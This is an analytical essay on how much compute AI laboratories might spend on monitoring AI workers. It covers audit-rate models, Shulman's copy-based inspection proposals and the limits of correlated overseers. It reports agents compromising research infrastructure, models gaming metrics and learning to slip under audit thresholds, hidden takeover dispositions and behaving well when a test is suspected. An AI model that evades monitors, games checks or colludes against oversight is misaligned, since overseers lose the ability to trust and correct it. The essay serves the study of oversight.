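# Oversight overhead when AI workers can be copied at almost no cost

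## What work and oversight cost when workers are software

Oversight overhead is the computing power an organisation uses to check AI workers, per unit of computing power it uses for the work itself. How large it should be is a question from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm. The question has become practical because AI companies now hand much of their own research to agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, the total running time of the company's research agents was below the total working time of its research staff. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

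A *worker* here is an AI instance that does the research or other task itself, which is called the *object-level work*. An *overseer* is an AI instance or a person that checks the worker's actions or outputs. A human firm can afford few supervisors per worker, because each one draws a salary and took years to learn the trade. A new copy of an AI overseer doesn't need to be hired or trained. A model good enough to do a job is often good enough to check it, so a laboratory with enough chips could run one, nine, or even ninety overseers for each worker, but those chips would then be unavailable for other uses.

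### Copying a model and running it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets those numbers once, at great expense, but copying the file afterwards takes little storage or time. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that a copy of an expert AI engineer would keep the original's skills, judgment and tacit knowledge, so a firm could spread the cost of educating it over thousands of copies. The same would be true of an AI auditor.

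Copying an AI worker costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies memory on specialised chips and uses electricity for every word it reads or writes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training takes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost and the computation behind each "digital worker" as a variable one. A larger model costs more to train but needs less computation per worker on hard tasks. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computation a day in mid-August 2026, at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

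How many copies a company can run depends heavily on how much computation each one uses. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Similarly, an AI overseer that reasons at length before each verdict may cost many times as much to run as one that reads quickly. Estimates of the AI workforce therefore need care. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the amount of text a laboratory's models process in a day by the amount a person gets through in reading, thinking and writing. It arrives at 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*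 (2026) warns that the number of copies is a poor measure of capability, partly because copies need energy, tools and maintenance, and their outputs may not be independent.

Copying an AI worker avoids the costs of recruitment, training and salary, but running the copy still has an opportunity cost, the value of the best thing the same chips could have done instead. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates that a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars may already match the raw computation of a human brain. An AI that used such a chip as efficiently as a brain does, working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, would do close to a million dollars' worth of work. If the chip is moved to oversight, the electricity bill stays the same, but its owner forgoes the value of that work. If the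 owner can buy a second chip for the overseer, the cost falls to the price of that chip. The cost of oversight therefore depends on whether more chips are available. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) describes a hardware shortage that companies cannot solve by spending more, so model development, customer service and chip rental compete for the same machines.

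OpenAI has published a small measurement of this competition. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, though they cover just one week at one company.

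In research, the compute used to run an AI worker could often run an experiment instead. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experimental compute is the bottleneck of AI research, so a laboratory should run zero copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human. Similarly, an overseer is worth running only if the benefit of stopping faulty experiments before they start, or of preventing harm, outweighs the compute it uses.

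### A research pipeline and its checks

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a finer list, with more than sixty tasks under six headings, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by those headings, research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August. A fully automated pipeline would put AI workers at every stage. Suppose a worker has the brief of making a language model state fewer falsehoods:

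1. Propose. The worker reads earlier results and suggests a method, say a new set of training examples. An overseer can compare the proposal with the brief and judge whether a good result would mean anything.
2. Code. The worker writes the training program and the test. An overseer reads the changes for bugs, and for anything the task did not call for, such as a line that copies test answers into the training data.
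3. Run. The worker launches the experiment and tends it. An overseer follows the commands, files and network connections that the worker uses.
4. Analyse. The worker turns raw results into tables and decides which runs count. An overseer can recompute the figures from the logs and look for runs that the worker left out.
5. Report. The worker writes up its findings for people or for other workers to build on. An overseer checks whether the claims follow from the evidence, before an error can spread.

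Such teams exist. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude models proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared findings and code with one another.

Every check in the list is *monitoring*, which means checking particular actions or outputs during the work or soon after it. Epoch AI also uses "monitoring runs" to mean watching a training run and fixing its faults, which is object-level work. The 79 percent success rate on training-run checks that Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents therefore measures skill at tending experiments, not how well an agent would catch a dishonest worker. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff, but is feasible with AI agents, which leave logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity.

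*Incentive design* means choosing rewards, penalties and tests so that honest work is the worker's best policy. It applies both to the rewards used in training and to the score that decides which results go forward. A worker can game a bad score. In the example above, a model can avoid stating any falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that researchers will choose among thousands of AI-generated proposals with little time to understand any of them, and calls for metrics that hold up even when the worker is trying to beat them. One remedy is a second test that the worker never sees and that the laboratory applies to a random sample of results. Because any result might be tested, the worker has a reason to be honest in all of them, though the laboratory pays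 to test only the sample.

A *model audit* investigates a model's dispositions, such as whether it cheats when it believes nobody is looking. The audit should take place before the pipeline starts and again whenever a new version of the model comes in. All copies share the same weights, so the result is relevant to every copy, and the compute spent on the audit is spread across them. An audit that uses as much compute as a thousand worker-days adds 0.1 percent to the compute used by ten thousand workers running for a hundred days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation even earlier, before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns sealed-off computing environments to the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring to the stage when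 staff use a model internally.

### The compute budget

Let C be the pipeline's total compute, W the part that goes to object-level work and M the part that goes to oversight of every kind. Then

C = W + M

The *oversight share* is s = M/C, and the *oversight overhead* is h = M/W, which works out as

h = s/(1 − s)

| Oversight share s | Work W, if C = 100 | Oversight M, if C = 100 | Overhead h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
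| 10% | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 9 |

If an overseer uses as much compute as a worker, h is also the number of overseers per worker. The overhead rises slowly at first and then very steeply as oversight's share of compute grows. Raising the share from 10 to 15 percent reduces object-level work by about 6 percent. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent halves the remaining object-level work, and h goes from 9 to 19. A laboratory that wanted a 90 percent share without losing any object-level work would need ten times the compute.

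These numbers depend on what an overseer does. Reading a worker's research takes much less compute than replicating it, at least where experiments are large. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company in 2027 spends 35 percent of its compute on experiments and 6 percent on running about a million copies of its AI researchers, so object-level research takes 41 percent. Giving each worker one overseer that only reads and thinks would take another 6 percent of the company's compute, an overhead of about 0.15. If the overseers also reran every experiment, the overhead would be 1.

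Suppose 90 percent of a pipeline's resources went to oversight, and the checking was perfect, so that every result the pipeline used was sound. The pipeline would still produce only a tenth as many results as it would without oversight. If only the number of sound results matters, that share is worthwhile only when fewer than one in ten unchecked results would have been sound. If bad results also do harm, it can be worthwhile at much lower error rates. For example, if one unchecked result in a hundred is bad, the smaller output is worth more when each bad result does more damage than 89 sound ones do good. Very heavy oversight is therefore easier to justify as protection against rare disasters than as ordinary quality control, though both justifications assume that the checking works.

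### Time, attention and the price of safety

Oversight also takes time, and a project slows down if a worker has to wait for a verdict before each action. Nine overseers reading at once cause hardly more delay than one, but nine rounds of argument take nine times as long as one round because each answers the last. Checking an action afterward causes no delay, but it is too late to prevent the action.

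The third resource is human attention, which copying agents does not increase. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, researchers who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. People also still steer much of that work. At OpenAI, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues expect automation to free researchers from routine coding but also to produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review. They call the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*. They note that spare capacity does not close this gap by itself, because a company may leave that capacity unused to save money or time.

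Compute can replace some of this attention. *Scalable oversight* methods use AI to help an overseer judge work it could not judge alone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls scalable oversight one of the two leading candidates for getting AI agents to reliably do *fuzzy tasks*, which are tasks whose quality can be assessed only through fallible opinion.

The *alignment tax* is the extra burden of a safe system over an unsafe one, and oversight compute is only part of it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks, and training compute dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI does not call this an alignment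 tax, but it fits the definition, and most of the burden was lost time, which an overhead ratio would not include. *AI control*, the family of safety measures meant to hold even if a worker is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), also involves trading off safety against usefulness and the resources used for checking.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose each overseer misses 30 percent of bad results, independently of the others. Nine overseers, an overhead of 9, would together let through about two in every 100,000 bad results. Now suppose 5 percent of bad results contain a mistake that every copy of the model overlooks. If c is that share, m is each overseer's miss rate on the remaining bad results, and k is the number of overseers, the fraction that slips through is c + (1 − c)mᵏ. With m still at 30 percent, five overseers let through 5.2 percent and nine let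 through 5.0 percent, so nearly all the compute spent on the last four is wasted.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several overseers, or a worker and its overseer, tend to make together. One reason to expect them among copies, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, is that AI systems share weights, data and training. The paper adds that optimising the workers against human review leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that research is particularly hard to evaluate when neither experiments nor formal methods can test it, because an overseer then has little besides its own judgment to go on. In its post, Apollo Research asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars of compute into a predictable increase in safety. The answer for any proposed method depends on which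 failures more checking would remove.

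## Carl Shulman's proposals to staff oversight with copies

In 2010, long before language models could do research, Carl Shulman proposed staffing an inspectorate with copies of one trusted mind. His paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, is about brain emulations, which are software models that mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do almost any mental work the person could do. In a 2023 podcast interview about ordinary AI, Shulman suggested that governments might require 50 or 90 percent of AI activity to go to safety. Neither source includes an estimate of how much progress would be lost as a result, but a simple model gives a rough answer.

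### Copies of one trusted mind

The 2010 paper is mainly about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion when it serves the group's aims. Deletion matters because it makes copies more productive. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an employer could save an emulation at its daily peak, start a copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The same files could also supply staff with known loyalties:

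1. Save. The file fixes the emulation's motives at one moment, and every copy starts with them.
2. Test. Examiners put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, to find out where its loyalties lie.
3. Copy. Once a saved state has passed, the employer can start any number of copies from it.
4. Replace. Each copy works for a short time. Before experience can change its values, the employer deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same file.

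The tests are expensive, but as with a model audit, their cost is spread over every copy.

Shulman imagined billions of such copies, all with the same values, staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. There could be one observer for each of the other residents. If an observer needs as much compute as the resident it watches, the overhead is 1, meaning that observers use half of all compute. Shulman saw that a government could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction, to protect a liberal constitution, or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

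A foreign government can't rely on a force of identical observers if it doesn't trust whoever chose them. Shulman therefore proposed joint inspection teams for treaties, with each side contributing copies of an emulation it trusts. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all members would see the same sensor feeds. Any member could raise the alarm without the others' agreement. Messages would be public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. Regular resets to the saved state would erase what the inspectors had learned, so a country could admit them without giving away its secrets. A mixed team also protects better against correlated errors, because one side's emulation may not share the other's flaws.

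### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values would cost more than Shulman allowed. Hanson argued that it is far from obvious that a large mind's values can be separated from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. This is a serious objection to using copies as overseers, because the scheme depends on a test that can tell loyal minds from disloyal ones.

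Hanson also thought that relying on short-lived copies of one emulation would slow innovation. Emulations that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind afterwards. The emulation that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Making emulations more loyal might also reduce their mental agility, because evolution and culture have already fitted human minds to loyal teams.

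Hanson thought contracts and property rights could secure most of the same coordination more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This approach relies on incentives rather than on Shulman's selection for loyalty. Hanson did expect workers on a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and to coordinate somewhat better as a result, but he questioned whether this would extend to a whole civilisation. A laboratory's monitoring team is much smaller than that, so the objections about testing and specialisation matter more here than the one about scale.

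### From emulations to trained models

Shulman's argument always covered intelligent software in general, not only brain emulations, as a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, shows. In a forum thread about the reply, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a comment apparently by Shulman adds that brain emulation probably won't come first.

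A language model is easier to save, copy and replace than an emulation. Its weights are the saved state, and every new session starts from them unless the developer gives the model a memory. Hanson's point about lost learning still applies. An overseer that starts afresh every hour has no memory of a worker's odd behavior the day before, so it may miss sabotage that unfolds over several days. Notes from earlier overseers would restore that memory, but they would also give a dishonest worker or overseer a way to influence later overseers.

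Knowledge of the mind being copied does not carry over from emulations to language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", because they would copy specific people and share human values. An employer could choose someone with a long record of honesty, but a language model has no comparable history. Its dispositions come from training, which may also have taught it to behave well when it suspects a test. Shulman took this possibility seriously in the 2023 interview, saying that a model might look for inconsistencies that reveal that a situation is staged.

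Identical copies are also riskier when nobody knows the original well. Shulman pointed out in 2023 that schemes in which some AIs police others fail if all of them want to take over and see a chance to act together. If the approved weights contain a hidden disposition to do this, a billion overseers running on them will share it. This is the term c in the earlier formula for independent and shared mistakes, and extra copies don't reduce it. One remedy, by analogy with joint inspection teams, is to take the overseers from models with different training.

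### Half or nine tenths of AI activity

The 50 and 90 percent figures come from Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel asked how people could judge an AI's ideas for safety if they could barely understand them. Shulman answered that there was a lot of room for work people could understand. He said that perhaps a few hundred people were trying to avert an AI catastrophe, while thousands or tens of thousands were making AI more capable. Less than 1 percent of the effort went to safety, he said, so raising it to 5 or 10 percent, let alone 50 or 90, would be an enormous increase. He added that if AI could do much of the work, governments could require companies to spend that much on safety.

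Shulman would put much of the money into safety research that improves oversight, including work on "neural lie detectors", which look inside a model for signs that it is lying. Researchers could train a model to state falsehoods without setting off the detector, and see whether it eventually succeeds. The 90 percent covers both this research and checking, which leaves only 10 percent for everything else.

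The case for devoting so many resources to oversight depends on people being able to verify results they couldn't produce themselves. In Shulman's example, an AI gets control of the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and has to break into the system and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the researchers know that the attack worked, even if they would never have found or understood the flaw it used. This test works well for defences because success is visible. It helps less with a safety proposal that contains a subtle mistake, because the mistake produces no such visible sign.

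Shulman also preferred many small models to a few brilliant ones. Each would work separately on one piece of a problem, making it harder for any of them to create something like Stuxnet, a computer worm used for sabotage, alongside its assigned work. When Patel asked whether this would also make the problem harder to solve, Shulman agreed that the work would go more slowly, but saw this as a good use of slack, the time a developer has before it must move on. Shulman expected the slowdown to be smaller in machine learning than in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, where results depend more on exceptional ability.

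In the interview, Shulman relied heavily on this plan. He estimated the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He attributed about half of the chance of avoiding one to preparation beforehand, and about half to a "genuinely terrifying" final period, lasting a few months or hopefully longer, in which AI does most of the safety research and people check the results.

### What a lead of some months buys

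In the emulation version of the plan, Salamon imagined a country four years ahead of its rivals, with emulations that run at a thousand times human speed. That lead would give it four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures.

Two linked posts from 2023 made a more careful estimate for language models. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* works out how many copies a developer could run on the chips that trained the model. Such models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has p parameters (the numbers in its weights) and its training text has m tokens per parameter. Processing one token in training takes about three times as much computation as processing one in use. If training lasts N seconds, the same chips can afterwards process

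3mp/N tokens per second.

The cost per token cancels out when calculating how many copies a developer can run. A larger model costs more to run, but it also needs more training data and therefore more chips, so its developer can run more copies.

A companion post on automating alignment research then asks what a cautious coalition of companies or countries could do with those copies. The combined estimate makes these assumptions:

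- The coalition trains its model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023, with 20 tokens of text per parameter. This gives a model with 11 trillion parameters and about 22 million tokens per second, which the companion post rounds to 20 million.
- After training, all of those chips run copies of the model.
- On average, 100 tokens produce as much progress on alignment as one second of a human researcher's time, and do so safely.
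- Those 100 tokens divide into ten parallel streams of ten. Each stream runs at 50 tokens per second, so a second of human work takes a fifth of a second.
- The copies work 24 hours a day and human researchers work eight, which raises the speed advantage from 5 to 15.
- The coalition keeps its lead, without leaks or theft, until further progress would be too dangerous. It then stops developing more capable AI and puts everything into alignment.

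The companion post concludes that each month of lead is equivalent to 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months, so a six-month lead would be equivalent to seven and a half years of their work. The post's stated assumptions give about 40,000 researchers. Its figure is lower because it counts the longer working day in each researcher's speed and then reduces the headcount for it as well. That roughly threefold difference matters less than the assumed rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second, which the post describes as more or less made up. At 1,000 tokens, the workforce would be a tenth as large.

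A reader's comment on *Before smart AI* offers a rough check. At the time, the median AI-written fix on a test of software repair used 2.6 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, one fix would equal more than seven hours of a researcher's time. But the supply of tokens has grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, running a trillion-parameter model. The low figure is for the very long inputs that agents often have. Even a quarter of it is six times the 2023 estimate, though it assumes a smaller model.

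The calculation leaves out two large uses of compute, experiments and oversight. In AI 2027's forecast, experiments took several times as much compute as the AI researchers themselves. If nine tenths of the tokens went to checking the other tenth, there would be 1,500 researchers instead of 15,000.

### The price of a large share

Losing nine tenths of the researchers doesn't have to mean losing nine tenths of the progress. Economists often assume that the rate of progress P rises with research effort according to a power law. With object-level compute W as the measure of effort,

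P = aW^λ

where a is a constant for everything else that affects progress. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the work can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, researchers increasingly duplicate each other's ideas or wait for each other's results. Since W = (1 − s)C, where C is total compute and s is the oversight share, dividing the rate with oversight by the rate without it gives

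progress kept = (1 − s)^λ

| λ | Progress kept at s = 50% | Progress kept at s = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% |
| 0.39 | 76% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 50% |

At a λ of 0.3, a laboratory could therefore spend 90 percent of its compute on oversight and still progress half as fast as before. At a λ of 1, it would progress a tenth as fast.

A low λ is partly bad for oversight, because safety research also has diminishing returns. Raising its share of effort from 1 to 90 percent would make it 90 times faster if λ were 1, but only about four times faster if λ were 0.3. The increase Shulman hoped for would then be much less valuable. Monitoring has less of this problem, because overseers can read a thousand separate logs without getting in each other's way.

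The same penalty reduces the value of a lead. If the "few hundred" people in safety research in 2023 numbered 300, a workforce of 15,000 would be 50 times larger. One month of its work at 15 times human speed would yield 62 years of progress at the 2023 pace if λ were 1, but just under six years if λ were 0.39, provided that experiments could keep up.

### Evidence on λ

The best estimate from software is for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared its efficiency gains with the number of tests its developers ran each day and found a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. The result is particularly relevant because tests are a form of experimental compute. But developers may run more tests when they expect improvements, which would distort the estimate. Stockfish is also a single program with a clear score for every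 change, unlike most AI research.

For the American economy as a whole, the same method gave a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so the data can't rule out zero. Research effort and productivity both rose steadily after 1948, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from that of ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

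Most models of AI progress borrow or assume a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from earlier work on economic growth. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says only that λ is at most 1. *GATE* starts from the Stockfish figure, then lowers it to 0.14 for money spent on research, because extra money doesn't buy proportionally more labour. That adjustment doesn't apply to a laboratory that moves chips it already owns.

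Nobody has published a good estimate for an AI laboratory. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, and found the evidence inconclusive on whether labour can replace experimental compute. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. An answer of 31 percent for doubling both would imply a λ of 0.39.

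λ may also change as the number of agents grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited either by its raw inputs or by the ability to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results together, whichever is scarcer. A laboratory with more agents than it can coordinate would lose almost nothing by moving the surplus to oversight. Better tools for coordinating agents would raise the price of oversight again, because those agents would then have useful research to do.

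### A rival that spends less

Shulman thought oversight was well worth some delay. He considered it "a clear win" to take one to three years over the transition to very advanced AI, instead of a few months, if doing so averted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. This calculation changes when a developer has a rival, because the rival may build the dangerous system first if the developer slows down.

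Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival with equal compute, and starts using 90 percent of its compute for oversight while the rival uses none. If f is the fraction of progress that the leader keeps, the rival catches up after 6/(1 − f) months. This takes 6.7 months if λ is 1, about 9 months if it is 0.5, and 12 months if it is 0.3. The rival catches up later when λ is low, but to match the rival's pace indefinitely the leader would need ten times as much compute, whatever λ is.

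Because compute is growing, the overhead can also be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. If a laboratory's compute grows at that rate and it permanently devotes 90 percent to oversight, it has as much compute for object-level work as it would otherwise have had 23 months earlier. For a 50 percent share, the delay is about 7 months. In standard growth models where ideas get harder to find, the laboratory's results eventually lag by the same amount of time, and λ determines only how quickly they reach that lag.

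If both developers spend 90 percent, neither gains on the other, so it matters that Shulman spoke of governments requiring such a share. In the interview, he described companies within months of each other, each tempted to take risks because a competitor would take them anyway. Giving in would not make a company much more dangerous than its rivals. He concluded that governments had to limit the race, but warned that they might set the standard too low.

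National rules face the same problem between states. The 2010 paper warned that a country that restricted emulations could fall far behind, perhaps in an economy that doubles every few weeks, and that other countries might abandon their own rules to avoid this. Joint inspection teams were meant to make an agreement between countries enforceable. By 2023, Shulman also wanted early experiments to show how dangerous the systems were. If researchers could show that a model was planning a takeover, each government would have a reason to slow down and to believe that the others would too.

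## Supervision in human firms, and what changes when supervisors are cheap

A human firm that spent 50 or 90 percent of its payroll on supervision would struggle to keep its prices competitive. Economists have studied why firms supervise, how often they should check workers, and how checking goes wrong. Most models assume that a supervisor's time is expensive. Some of the results no longer hold when supervision is cheap, but others depend instead on what a supervisor can see or what a worker has to lose.

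### Why firms supervise

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained supervision with the example of two people loading heavy cargo into a truck. The weight of the cargo doesn't show how hard each of them lifted. If they split the proceeds equally, a worker who slacks off saves all the effort but bears only half the lost income. A firm can solve this problem by appointing someone to watch both workers and pay them accordingly, tasks that Essential Scholars (2023) describes as metering the productivity of inputs and rewarding those inputs. To keep the supervisor attentive, Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting that person keep whatever remains after paying everyone else.

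Cheap supervisors don't remove the problem, because it comes from joint production. Measuring each worker's contribution is easier in an AI pipeline, since logs show which worker did what, though not whose idea made an experiment succeed. But an AI overseer owns nothing, so a share of the profits gives it no obvious reason to be careful.

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling looked more broadly at any arrangement in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. According to TheoryHub's *Agency costs*, they defined the cost of such an arrangement as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding is whatever the agent does to guarantee good conduct, such as accepting limits on its authority. The residual loss is the damage from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen.

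A principal should buy monitoring until the next unit costs more than it saves. Suppose that m units of monitoring reduce the residual loss to 100/(1 + m). At a price of 4 per unit, the principal should buy 4 units, which cost 16 and leave a loss of 20. At a price of 0.04, the principal should buy 49 units, which cost about 2 and leave a loss of 2. In this example, the lower price justifies about twelve times as much monitoring but much less spending on it. A 90 percent oversight share makes sense only if additional monitoring keeps preventing expensive losses.

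*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same three costs to AI agents. An agent's decisions can diverge from the principal's wishes because nobody can fully specify an objective, or because the agent reads sources that the principal never sees. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, "has no purchase" on such an agent, so the principal has to rely on monitoring and built-in constraints. Giving the agent more freedom reduces the cost of reviewing its actions but increases the residual loss. Where review is cheap, the principal has less reason to grant that freedom.

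### The audit rate that deters cheating

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treated breaking the law as a choice that depends on the gain, the chance of punishment and its severity. Catching offenders takes police and courts, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. A government can therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more.

The same reasoning gives the audit rate a firm needs. Suppose a worker can gain g by cheating. The firm audits a fraction p of all jobs, and each audit of a dishonest job has a probability d of exposing the cheating. If that happens, the worker loses the gain and pays a penalty F. An honest worker neither gains nor loses anything. The average payoff from cheating is

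(1 − pd)g − pdF

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g/(d(g + F))

The table shows the required audit rate when the gain is 10.

| Penalty F | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182% | 114% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 160% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 100 | 18% | 11% | 10% |

With a penalty of 10 and a detection probability of 0.8, the firm has to audit 62.5 percent of jobs to deter cheating. With a penalty of 1, cheating still earns an average of 1.2 even if the firm audits every job. The firm would then also have to raise either the penalty to 2.5 or the detection probability to 0.91.

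Cheap auditors let a firm check more jobs, which raises p, but the chance that each audit detects cheating, d, rises only if the auditors are better. A second audit of the same job raises detection from 80 to 96 percent if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the auditors are copies that share half of their mistakes, however, no number of them can detect more than 90 percent of cheating, and deterrence requires 91 percent when the penalty is 1. Auditing every job once may still be worthwhile because it lets the firm discard 80 percent of the dishonest work, although the workers have no reason to stop producing it.

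Becker's advice to audit rarely and punish heavily depends on auditors being expensive. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 reduces the number of audits by more than four fifths, which saves a lot of time if each audit takes an accountant a day. If reading every worker's output adds an overhead of about 0.15, as in the AI 2027 forecast, the higher penalty would reduce auditing overhead from 0.09 to 0.02. A laboratory could easily do without that reduction, especially if it has trouble finding a penalty that works.

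The formula also assumes that a worker who is caught loses the gain from cheating. If the worker keeps it, the required audit rate is g/(dF), which is 125 percent for a penalty of 10, so even auditing every job would not be enough. Undoing the results of cheating is therefore part of deterrence. False alarms also raise the required rate, because they punish honest workers. If audits wrongly flag 10 percent of the honest jobs they examine, the required rate for a penalty of 10 rises from 62.5 to 67 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for an AI worker and an AI auditor. In its model, deterrence is proportional to the true alarm rate minus the false alarm rate, so an overseer that flags every job has no deterrent effect.

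### What an AI worker can lose

Alchian and Demsetz pointed out that an employer can do little more to a worker than fire or sue them. Both penalties still threaten the worker's income. The possible penalties for an AI include withheld reward, retraining and replacement. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that changing an AI agent's incentives requires knowing what motivates it, or assuming that it responds to human-style incentives.

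*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends a version of that assumption. It treats agents as if they maximised their payment minus the cost of doing the task, partly because their providers do and may train the agents to make the same trade-off. Providers do have money to lose, and *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models companies that run AI systems for others and can lose a deposit if an audit exposes false results. In one example with a small deposit, no constant audit rate deters cheating, as in the table's 114 percent case, but a rate that rises with suspicion does. This could help a laboratory that buys AI work from another company, but a laboratory that ran its own workers would be paying the fine to itself.

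Withheld reward works differently because it acts through training. After a low score, training changes the model's weights so that the behavior becomes less likely, whether or not the model understands that it was punished. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentivized" in this limited sense. The trainer can set the penalty F at any number, so it is no longer limited. But the penalty is only as accurate as the overseer's verdict, and it has no further effect after training ends.

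*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's trade-off in training. Small language models earned rewards from an imperfect automatic grader. A better grader rechecked a random sample of their answers, replacing the original score and subtracting a fine if that score had been far too high. The expected fine was held constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Becker's model predicts that all these combinations should deter equally. Instead, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent improved the models' win rate in quality comparisons by about 4 points, while rare audits with severe fines were barely better than none.

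This result favors cheap, frequent checking. However, a higher audit rate also meant that more of the training signal came from the better grader, so some of the improvement may be due to better measurement rather than deterrence. Per audit, random checks were as effective as checks aimed at suspicious answers. Under the targeted rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, a first sign that the models were learning to evade it.

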